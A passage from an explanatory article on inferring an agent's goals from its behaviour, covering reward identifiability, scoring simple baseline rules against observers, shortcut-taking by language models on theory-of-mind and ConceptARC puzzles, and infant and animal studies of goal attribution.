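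They call the rest experimental unidentifiability, and illustrate it with an agent that takes the shortest path to a cell *x* from anywhere in a maze. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps a second cell, *y*, carries a smaller reward, and the agent passes through *y* whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. Both explanations fit the same policy. Moving the walls distinguishes them, and can also show how much *y* is worth. In one layout, the agent settles at *y* when *y* is four steps away and *x* is eleven. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a fifth, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of *x*.

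No rearrangement of walls removes another kind of ambiguity. Let the reward depend on the state *s* that the agent leaves, its action *a* and the state *s′* that it enters. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues credit Ng and others with proving in 1999 that this change, called *potential shaping*, always preserves the optimal policies. This is because the added terms cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), which cancels the Φ(s₁) term and leaves a Φ(s₂) term for the third step to cancel. Over an endless path, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't affect where it starts, so this term changes the value of every available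 action by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. A noisily rational agent's action probabilities don't change either, since they depend only on differences between the actions' values.

For example, suppose Anna's corridor has a water cooler, and Φ is 10 there and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. The new reward function adds 9 to her reward when she reaches the cooler and subtracts 10 when she leaves. If she leaves one step later, the 10 is discounted to 9, and the two cancel. If she stays, she loses 1 at every step, which also adds up to 9 after discounting. The new reward function therefore fits everything Anna does, although she has no interest in the cooler. An evaluator who assumed that the largest bonus in an inferred reward function marked the agent's goal could easily pick the cooler. Comparing the behavior that two reward functions produce in varied layouts is safer than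 comparing their numbers.

### Rational, anti-rational or scripted

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent plans. With people, it has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R together with a planner *p*, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Behavior reveals only the resulting policy, p(R). They suppose that the observer already knows this policy for every situation, so that it can predict the agent perfectly. Several pairs still fit:

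- a rational planner with the reward R
- an anti-rational planner, which does as badly as possible by its own reward, with the reward −R
- a planner that runs a fixed script whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most right now, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else

Four readings fit Anna's trip to the coffee machine. She may want coffee and be good at getting it. She may want to avoid coffee and be as bad at that as anyone could be. She may want nothing and be running a routine that takes her to the machine. Or she may want to make exactly the moves she makes. The second reading predicts the same behavior as the first because the minus signs cancel. Suppose the first reading gives Anna a reward *R* and a planner *p* that turns rewards into policies. If the planner −*p* responds to any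 reward as *p* would respond to its negative, then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*.

Conflict trials can't distinguish between these pairs. They can show that Anna follows the coffee machine when it moves, but every pair predicts that. This problem is worse than the one in the maze, where a new layout could show whether *y* was rewarding.

It also matters in practice, because an assistant that believed the second pair would hide the coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that an assistant could do little to protect itself from such mistakes. The assistant's regret is how far it falls short of the best result it could have achieved. Whatever it does, its regret under at least one compatible reward function will be half or more of the largest possible.

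Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the agent's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the simplest pair that fits the behavior, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into a planner that ignores its reward. The script with zero reward is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair. The anti-rational pair also takes only a little more code than the rational one, so we can't use simplicity to choose between R and −R.

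They also argue that the pair most people would consider sensible is probably longer than the script, because it has to specify how far a person's choices fall short of what they want. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, changed how much people would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even a complete record of what people pay doesn't include how much of each price is a mistake, and judgments about that vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The rest depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is a single symbol.

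The script in these arguments can be complicated in the everyday sense. Anna's would contain a complete route planner with the coffee machine as its destination, so the information about coffee would be in the planner instead of the reward function. ROTE's programs are ambiguous in the same way, since someone has to decide whether to read a program's destination as a goal or as part of the script.

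Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone can't supply them. Fairly weak assumptions would rule out the pairs listed above. If the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, it can't be the anti-rational planner. If rewards depend on outcomes and not on the agent's own actions, Anna can't just want to do whatever she does. To rule out the fixed script, the observer has to assume that the agent would act differently if it wanted something else.

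Defining a goal as an outcome that an agent tends to bring about includes an assumption of the first kind, that the agent wants what it achieves. This is reasonable for a robot that reliably finds its way around walls, but it would imply that a beginner who loses every game of chess wants to lose.

People face the same ambiguity, yet they often agree about what somebody wants and where that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. An observer in an evaluation may therefore disagree with human judges because it makes different assumptions, even if it has drawn every conclusion that the behavior justifies. An evaluator who uses planning agents can avoid much of this problem by telling the observer that the agents are competent, or by training it on competent agents.

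### Comparing a script with a planner

The observer can make progress if it considers only certain kinds of scripts and planners. Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A "device" in their terms is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a system that acts to achieve some goal. They average over many devices to get the probability M_d that a device would produce the observed moves, and over many agents to get the corresponding probability M_g. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

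P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The researchers tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The devices are simple scripts that choose each move from the last move and the kind of cell straight ahead. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible scripts. Each agent's goal is to reach one particular balloon. Agents usually take a shortest path but sometimes make mistakes, and the calculation averages over possible error rates. The researchers chose the triangle's paths, so the result describes how well each explanation fits a path and doesn't reveal a hidden goal.

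The scores in the table are the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better. A gap of 2.3 means that one explanation makes the path about ten times as probable as the other.

| Path of the triangle | Script-like explanation | Goal-directed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
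| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-following path without any goal, though somebody watching it might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. By contrast, the trip to the blue balloon counts as goal-directed even though it was slow, because a simple script would have been unlikely to get there.

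Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, whose 2009 paper treated understanding actions as inverse planning, had pointed out that people often switch goals partway, so Orseau and colleagues included the change of target. The score of 30.3 comes from a calculation that allows for switching. When they required the triangle to have one goal throughout, the goal-directed explanation scored 92.1, much worse than the script's 64.5, so one wrong assumption about the planner made a goal-directed path look scripted. The path also shows the problem from the office corridor. The calculation ruled out the magenta balloon early on, but it couldn't identify the green one as the target until the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

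For the random path, the calculation gives a 92% probability of a device, but both explanations fit the path badly. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, better than either. The formula compares only the explanations it includes, so an evaluator should add a random baseline and be wary of the result when no explanation beats it. The formula could also classify a triangle that toured the corners on purpose as a device, because none of the four goals involves corners.

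The comparison also depends on which scripts are allowed. If they included every computable program, with shorter ones more probable, one of them would be a general-purpose planner with a goal written into it, so the script-like explanation would never be much worse than the goal-directed one. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for long running times, which weakens this effect. In their experiments, the comparison works because the scripts' input extends only one cell ahead.

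A system that merely reacts can be easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing the network's mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Comparing the two descriptions therefore tests which is more useful for predicting the system, and the answer can differ from what an evaluator would find by reading the code.

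### Choosing what to change

Better evidence can replace some of the assumptions otherwise needed to infer a goal from behavior. Amin and Singh ask how quickly an experimenter could learn an agent's reward function by choosing the agent's surroundings. In the most favorable case, the experimenter can decide where every action leads. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states and keeps the chosen ones, which halves the candidates for the best state each time. The same procedure finds the worst state. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds until the agent is close to indifferent, the experimenter learns where each state's reward lies between those of the best and worst states.

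One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. With 100 states and an error of 1%, it takes roughly seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to place the others between these two.

A real experimenter can usually change much less, such as the position of walls. In Amin and Singh's simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best single-layout method misjudged some cell by more than 5 on average. They propose greedily choosing the next layout that is guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that this needs only slightly more layouts than the best possible strategy. An evaluator can apply the same idea informally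 by listing the goals that still fit the agent's behavior and building a layout in which they lead to different moves.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can resolve some ambiguities about an agent's reward by watching the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Their result applies to agents that keep their choices as random as the reward allows.

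But these results depend on knowing how the agent plans. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally. If it were instead anti-rational, always choosing the option it values least, an observer who made that assumption would mistake the worst state for the best, and further experiments would reinforce the mistake.

Looking inside an agent can help distinguish goals that produce the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money, or she may be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win. Two short programs, one for each motive, make the same call. In the first, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's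 behavior and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who can read the programs can tell the motives apart, as long as a variable named "chance of winning" really stands for that.

With a real Alice, we might show her Bob's cards and see whether she calls when she is certain to win. If she does, most people would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this conclusion already relies on the normative assumption that she is not trying to lose and failing.

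### Errors in the model of the agent

No model of human planning is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error can distort the inferred goal. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give the example of a person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. The person goes to the reward at the bottom because it is the only one close enough to see. A noisily rational agent would go there only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the one at the top, so an observer that assumes noisy rationality overrates the bottom reward. In tests on random decision problems and a driving simulation, using the wrong model of the planner hurt reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer when the observer knew which kind it was dealing with.

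*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how the size of the error in an observer's model of a person affects the reward the observer infers. The paper describes the reward by a list of numbers, θ, and the observer chooses the θ that makes the person's actions most probable under its model. The model's error is measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's action probabilities match the person's and grows as they diverge. This comparison assumes the same θ for the model and the person, so it measures how well the model predicts people whose goals are known. That is different from predicting someone's next action from their past ones.

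Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, even a very accurate model of a person's behavior can lead to a badly wrong inference about θ. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation and for whom each observed action was the most likely one, but whose real θ is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half its maximum possible value.

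In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Numbers near 1 are more rewarding when θ is near 1, and numbers near 0 are more rewarding when θ is near 0. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is near 0, and the person picked 1 because of a bizarre attraction to a tiny interval around it. The interval can be so narrow that the observer's model is almost exactly right about the person's choices overall, but the observer happened to see one of the few choices the model gets wrong.

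Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the quirk has to coincide with the observed actions. Their second result excludes these cases by requiring the probability of each action to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of the probability curves downward everywhere as θ changes, at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. Under this assumption,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

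The average on the left is over possible sets of observations, and the one on the right is over the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the squared error in θ. This result is reassuring because it means that improving models of people should improve inferences about what they want.

How reassuring the limit is depends on *c*. If behavior hardly changes with the goal, *c* is close to zero and the limit is too loose to be useful. While Anna's coffee machine and printer were in the same room, her steps didn't depend on her goal, so even perfect predictions of her steps wouldn't have helped identify it. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that only one θ is consistent with the person's behavior.

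The log-concavity assumption can also fail in ordinary cases. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it doesn't become more attractive again as the reward grows further. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

Their experiments support the optimistic view for several realistic biases. In grids with lava, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, or cared too little about the future. In the video game *Lunar Lander*, simulated pilots misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. In both settings, small modeling errors led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded games played by ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity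 and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this network with a near-optimal pilot. The more weight a model gave to the imitation network, the more accurately the observer located the pad.

These tests were fairly easy because each had a single unknown number, such as the position of the pad, and the observer already knew what kind of thing the person wanted. The mixed models also approached the human data in a straight line, while a model built by researchers could be wrong in ways that mislead the observer more. The results suggest that an observer can tolerate small errors when it chooses among a few well-separated goals. They don't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a rational planner with the reward R and an anti-rational one with −R can both have a modeling error of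 zero.

### Which ambiguities matter

An observer doesn't always need to identify the goal exactly. To test whether exact identification is necessary, Skalse and colleagues propose working out what each reward function that fits the data implies for the intended use. If they all imply the same thing, the ambiguity is harmless for that use.

By this test, many kinds of data are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where the observer collected them. These include the behavior of a noisily rational agent, which leaves less ambiguity than a perfect agent's behavior does. A noisily rational agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so its behavior shows how much better the best action is, whereas a perfect agent's behavior shows only which action is best. But to use this information, the observer has to know the form of the noise, including the value of β.

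An ambiguity about an agent's goal that is harmless in one environment can become serious in another. Suppose a drinks machine has one button, which gives coffee half the time and tea the other half, and Anna values pressing it at 5. She might value coffee at 10 and tea at 0, or the reverse, or both at 5. She behaves the same way in each case, because only the average affects her decision. If someone replaces the machine with one that gives only tea, pressing the button could be worth 0, 5 or 10 to her, and her past behavior doesn't show which.

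Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on which outcome occurs, then wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, the old data place no limit on what that action is worth on average. The result doesn't apply if rewards depend only on the agent's state and action, so it depends partly on which reward functions the observer considers possible.

For each question in an evaluation, an evaluator can check whether every reward function that fits the agent's behavior implies the same answer. They all do for "Will Anna press the button on the old machine?", so the evaluator can mark a reply right or wrong. They imply different answers to "Will she press it on the new one?", so an observer that says it can't tell should get full marks. To make the second question answerable, the evaluator could first show the observer Anna choosing between coffee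 and tea, and then walking some distance to get one of them.

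## Measuring how well simple rules score

Even when a question about an agent has a single right answer, an observer may reach it by following a simple rule. Before testing any observer, the evaluator can measure how well such a rule scores.

### Scoring the rules before the observer

The procedure starts with a list of simple rules that might predict the agent. For an agent that moves around a grid and collects objects, five are nearly always worth trying:

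- most common action: it does what it did most often in the episodes shown
- last action repeated: it does what it just did
- nearest object: it goes to the object closest in a straight line
- same place as before: it goes where it ended up last time, whatever is there now
- shortest path: it goes to the object it can reach in the fewest steps, counting detours around walls

The evaluator writes each rule as a short program and runs it on the test set with the same information and grading as the observer. For example, the evaluator has to calculate the most common action from the episodes the observer saw, not from the answer key.

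Researchers can find more rules to test by reading the code that generates the trials, which may place objects in regular ways that its author didn't intend. They can also look at an observer's mistakes. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference lecture, Melanie Mitchell recommends that when a model scores 88%, researchers study the 12% it got wrong.

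For each rule, the evaluator then splits the test set into agreement trials and conflict trials. If *p* is the share of agreement trials,

overall accuracy = p × accuracy on agreement trials + (1 − p) × accuracy on conflict trials

When the right answers are based on the agent's goal, *p* is also the rule's score, because the rule gets every agreement trial right and every conflict trial wrong.

Suppose a test has 1,000 trials, and the nearest-object rule agrees with the goal on 850 of them.

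| | 850 agreement trials | 150 conflict trials | All 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 765 right (90%) | 135 right (90%) | 900 right (90%) |
| Observer B | 850 right (100%) | 50 right (33%) | 900 right (90%) |
| Nearest-object rule | 850 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 850 right (85%) |

A and B have the same overall score, but B mostly goes wrong when the nearest object isn't the one the agent wants. An observer who scores 90% overall could get as few as 33% of these conflict trials right. The overall score alone guarantees that an observer gets more than half of them right only if it is above 92.5%. If half of the trials were conflict trials, a score of 90% would guarantee at least 80% on them.

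### How many conflict trials are enough

An accuracy *a* measured on *n* independent trials has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For B's accuracy of 33%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 150 conflict trials and 12 points with 15. The approximate 95% ranges in the table use Wilson's method, which works better than the standard error when there are few trials.

| Conflict trials right | Accuracy | 95% range |
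|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | 33% | 15% to 58% |
| 50 of 150 | 33% | 26% to 41% |
| 14 of 15 | 93% | 70% to 99% |
| 135 of 150 | 90% | 84% to 94% |

With 15 conflict trials, the evaluator can't tell whether B follows the rule or guesses. An observer that picks at random between two objects gets five or fewer right about 15% of the time. With 150 trials, it would get 50 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tests.

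These ranges are too narrow if the trials aren't independent. An observer that misjudges an agent's goal will often get every move in that episode wrong, so 150 conflict trials from 15 episodes may provide little more information than 15 independent trials.

### Scores below chance

With two objects to choose from, an observer that guesses at random gets about half of the trials right, on both agreement and conflict trials. B scored 100% on agreement trials and 33% on conflict trials, which is what we would expect if it followed the nearest-object rule on two conflict trials out of three. A score clearly below chance therefore suggests that the observer is responding to something systematic that points to the wrong object.

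When there are more than two options, an observer that follows a rule can still score as if it were guessing. Suppose there are four objects, and an observer gets 25% of the conflict trials right. If it is guessing, its wrong answers should be spread evenly over the other three objects. If every wrong answer is the nearest object, it is following the rule "choose the nearest object" on three trials out of four. The evaluator should record which wrong answer the observer gave on each trial.

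A low score can have other causes too. The answer key may be reversed. The observer may have understood the question differently, or reasoned correctly from a false assumption about the scene.

### Second rules and blends

A high score on conflict trials is evidence only that the observer isn't using the rule that defines them. Suppose the nearest object is the wrong answer in 150 trials, and in 120 of those the right object is where the agent went last time. An observer that follows the rule "same place as before" would get 80% of these conflict trials right without representing a goal.

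A blend of rules can do better still. Suppose the two objects are almost equally far away in all 150 conflict trials and in 50 of the agreement trials. Suppose also that "same place as before" is right in 160 of these 200 trials. A blend that chooses the nearest object when the distances clearly differ, and the previous place when they don't, would get 800 + 160 = 960 trials right, more than either A or B.

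The best defense is to include trials in which every rule on the list makes a different prediction from the one based on the goal. The evaluator can also search for a good blend of the rules by training a small decision tree, a program that applies a few yes-or-no tests in sequence, to combine their predictions. The evaluator should train the tree on half of the trials and score it on the other half. An observer should have to beat that score too. No list of rules is complete, so even these checks can't rule out a shortcut that nobody thought of.

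### Shortcuts in text-based tests of theory of mind

These problems became hard to ignore when researchers began testing language models with stories in which a character holds a false belief. In the best-known kind, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, but the rule "name the place where the object was first" gives the same answer. If every story in the test involves a false belief, the rule is always right and the test has no conflict trials.

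Le and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this with a dataset called ToMi. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) describes ToMi as containing more than 1,000 computer-generated stories, processed further to remove accidental cues. Some stories omit or repeat information so that the familiar answer is wrong, and the questions also cover what really happened.

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. His set had no stories in which the character's belief was true. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made eight small changes to stories the model had passed. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", can't see inside and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes it contains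 chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave 95%. It gave 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, one character moves a cat while the other is out, and GPT-3.5 expected even the character who had moved the cat to believe it was in its old place.

When asked which food Sam would be delighted to find in the transparent bag, the model favored popcorn, but an extra space before one sentence changed its answer to chocolate.

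Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. He says that if a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails at 213 × 261, nobody should report that it multiplies with over 99% success. In the formula, *p* is so close to 1 that the conflict trials hardly affect the total. He also worries that a public generator of altered stories would become training material, so later models could pass without anyone learning what they understood.

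Shapira and colleagues tested such alterations on a larger scale. On stories about moved objects, GPT-4 scored 97.5% when the character's belief was false. When the containers were transparent, or the object was on them instead of in them, it scored 0%, answering as though the character couldn't see that the object had moved. An older model, davinci-002, had scored 67% and 71% on these altered stories. There were only 73 questions about moved objects across five kinds of story, but the 0% scores are unlikely to be due to chance, since a model guessing between two places would get ten in a row wrong less than once in 1,000 attempts.

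They also compared 15 language models with a simple rule that always gives a dataset's most frequent answer. On several datasets, the best model did about as well as the rule, and on one about tactless remarks, it did worse.

The failures on altered stories don't necessarily mean that the models couldn't represent beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container stories a little at a time to find which step went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. Stating this in the story removed many of the errors, according to an overview by Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A model with this problem could be reasoning well about Sam's beliefs, but from a mistaken premise about what she can see.

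### Reasoning models and altered stories

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on most of these changes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations because the originals might have been in the models' training data. They report scores on two questions for each of seven alterations. Claude scored 10 of 14 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini also did well on most of the stories.

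None of the models fully passed the stories about objects moved between transparent containers or from one surface to another. In the second kind, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and described the story as a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning summary. De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving these stories requires picturing the scene. The wording may also explain the failures. In Ullman's version the character looks around the room, but in this one Adu only comes in and doesn't know what happened. Claude's answer is therefore defensible, and the study has no human answers for comparison. Each alteration appears in just one new story, so these results can't establish how reliable the models are.

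De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi. The results are given separately for stories in which the character's belief is false and stories in which it is true.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |
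| o1, low reasoning effort | 98.5% | 37% | 68% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5% | 90% | 59% |

With extra reasoning, o3-mini's average score barely changed, but it went from answering about two-thirds of each kind of question correctly to answering nearly all the false-belief questions and few of the true-belief ones correctly. That is close to how the rule "the character is mistaken" would score, with the true-belief questions as its conflict trials. Extra reasoning doesn't always push a model toward this rule, since it improved o1's true-belief score. All of these models are at least a year old, so the results don't show how the strongest current ones would do.

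### Correct answers from the wrong rule

Another way to detect a shortcut is to ask the observer what rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles don't involve agents, but like most prediction tests, they are usually scored only on whether the output is correct.

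OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. The researchers then classified the rules that solvers stated. The table covers only puzzles for which the solver produced the correct grid.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit the examples | Unclassifiable or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
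| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

For o3 and Gemini, more than a quarter of the correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one. In one puzzle, the solver has to work out which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom. Claude's rule picked the color with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that color divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This gives the right answer for all of the puzzle's examples and test grids, so more of the same trials would never have revealed the mistake. Revealing it would take a puzzle in which the bottom shape is not the least dense. In another puzzle, o3's rule combined two shortcuts. The rule for one color depended on how often that color appeared, and it also treated each example as a separate case.

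Several of the unintended rules used the digits that stood for colors in the text version of the puzzles. For example, o3 solved a puzzle about "above and below" by looking for the color with the largest number. To test whether models depend on the digits, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "?" and "&" in ARC-AGI-1, a related set of puzzles. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. Renaming the red block would test an observer of agents in the same way, because its predictions would change only if it relied on the name.

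A stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer. Rule and grid matched in over 90% of cases, which makes the rules informative but doesn't prove that the models used them. Across three runs of each model on a sample of puzzles, the model's rule fell into the same category every time for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. A correct rule can also accompany a wrong answer. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29%, partly because it misread the images.

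Two studies from late 2026 test whether a solver can reuse the rule it inferred. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) gave open-weight models ten test grids for each new puzzle instead of the usual few. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of puzzles. They passed five other tests of the same rule, such as writing it as a program and repairing a faulty example, for only 21% to 58%.

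Both drops occur partly because errors compound when every answer must be right. A solver that has the right rule but slips on 5% of grids gets all ten right only 60% of the time, and one that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time passes all five 44% of the time. An all-or-nothing score therefore can't distinguish a wrong rule from careless use of the right one. Checking which grids a solver gets wrong can help, because slips should be scattered, while a wrong rule should fail on every grid where its answer differs from the right rule's.

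An evaluator can use the same design to test observers by asking them to predict what one agent will do in ten different layouts. For each agent, the evaluator would then report how many predictions were right and whether the wrong ones fit any rule on the list.

### People use simple rules too

People also get right answers from simple rules, so it may seem unfair to count such rules against a machine. The ConceptARC results support this objection more than the headline comparison suggests. Beger and colleagues report that about 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 27% for o3. But they couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids. The human figure would be 26% if all of those rules were shortcuts, which is unlikely, and 9% if those grids were left out. The size of the gap between people and o3 therefore depends on which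 rules those people were using.

People saw the puzzles as colored pictures, so they had no digits to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they received the puzzles as numbers, but nobody has tested this. Hu and colleagues noted that people also do worse on altered false-belief stories.

Using a shortcut doesn't by itself show that a machine lacks an ability people have. To compare the two, the evaluator has to give people the same conflict trials in the same format. If people get 60% of them right, a machine that also gets 60% has done no worse than they have.

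The objection means that a high overall score isn't good evidence that a person understands a goal, but that doesn't make the score better evidence that a machine does.

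## How studies of infants and animals separate goals from surface cues

Psychologists who study infants and animals can't ask their subjects which rule they used, so they have to rely on conflict trials. Critics have proposed simple rules that could explain the results without any understanding of goals, and some of those rules have held up.

### Swapping the objects

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a person reaching for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left with a ball on the right. She repeated the reach until the infants looked at it much less than they had at first, a procedure known as habituation. She then swapped the toys, and the person reached either for the ball, which was now in the bear's old place, or for the bear in its new place. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) recounts that 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer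 when the person reached for the ball.

This is a *violation-of-expectation test*, which compares the observer's surprise at two outcomes, only one of which fits the agent's goal. Researchers use looking time to measure surprise, because infants tend to look longer at what they didn't expect. An infant following the rule "she reaches to the left" should have found the reach for the bear more surprising, so the result is evidence that infants weren't using that rule.

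However, one outcome had a new toy and the other a new direction, and infants may simply notice toys more than directions. Woodward therefore repeated the test with an inanimate object about the size of an arm. Nine-month-olds who watched it touch the toy didn't show the pattern. Neither did 6-month-olds who watched an object with finger-like parts grasp the toy.

Researchers have found similar contrasts in animals. *Unwilling or unable* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which dogs showed the same looking pattern when a person touched one of two objects, but not when a black box did. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reports that apes of four species looked ahead to the object a person usually reached for, even after it had changed places, but made no such predictions about a mechanical claw. The ape study is closer to a machine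 evaluation because it measures a prediction made before the hand arrives. However, infants, dogs and apes have all seen more people than claws or moving boxes, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the difference.

Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) also point out that someone who picks the bear over the ball may want the bear or may want to avoid the ball, though researchers usually assume they want the bear. Replacing one of the toys can distinguish these goals, but swapping the toys' positions can't. If a duck replaces the ball, a person who wants the bear should still choose it, while a person who was avoiding the ball has no reason to prefer either toy.

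An infant could also have learned only that this hand goes with the bear. This association predicts the right toy wherever the bear is, so more swaps won't reveal it. The experimenter can reveal it only by keeping the destination the same and changing how the agent should get there.

### Removing the obstacle

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used a computer animation to separate goals from surface cues. A small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. After the infants had habituated, the researchers removed the barrier, and the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. Infants in a comparison group, who had watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, didn't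 look longer at the jump.

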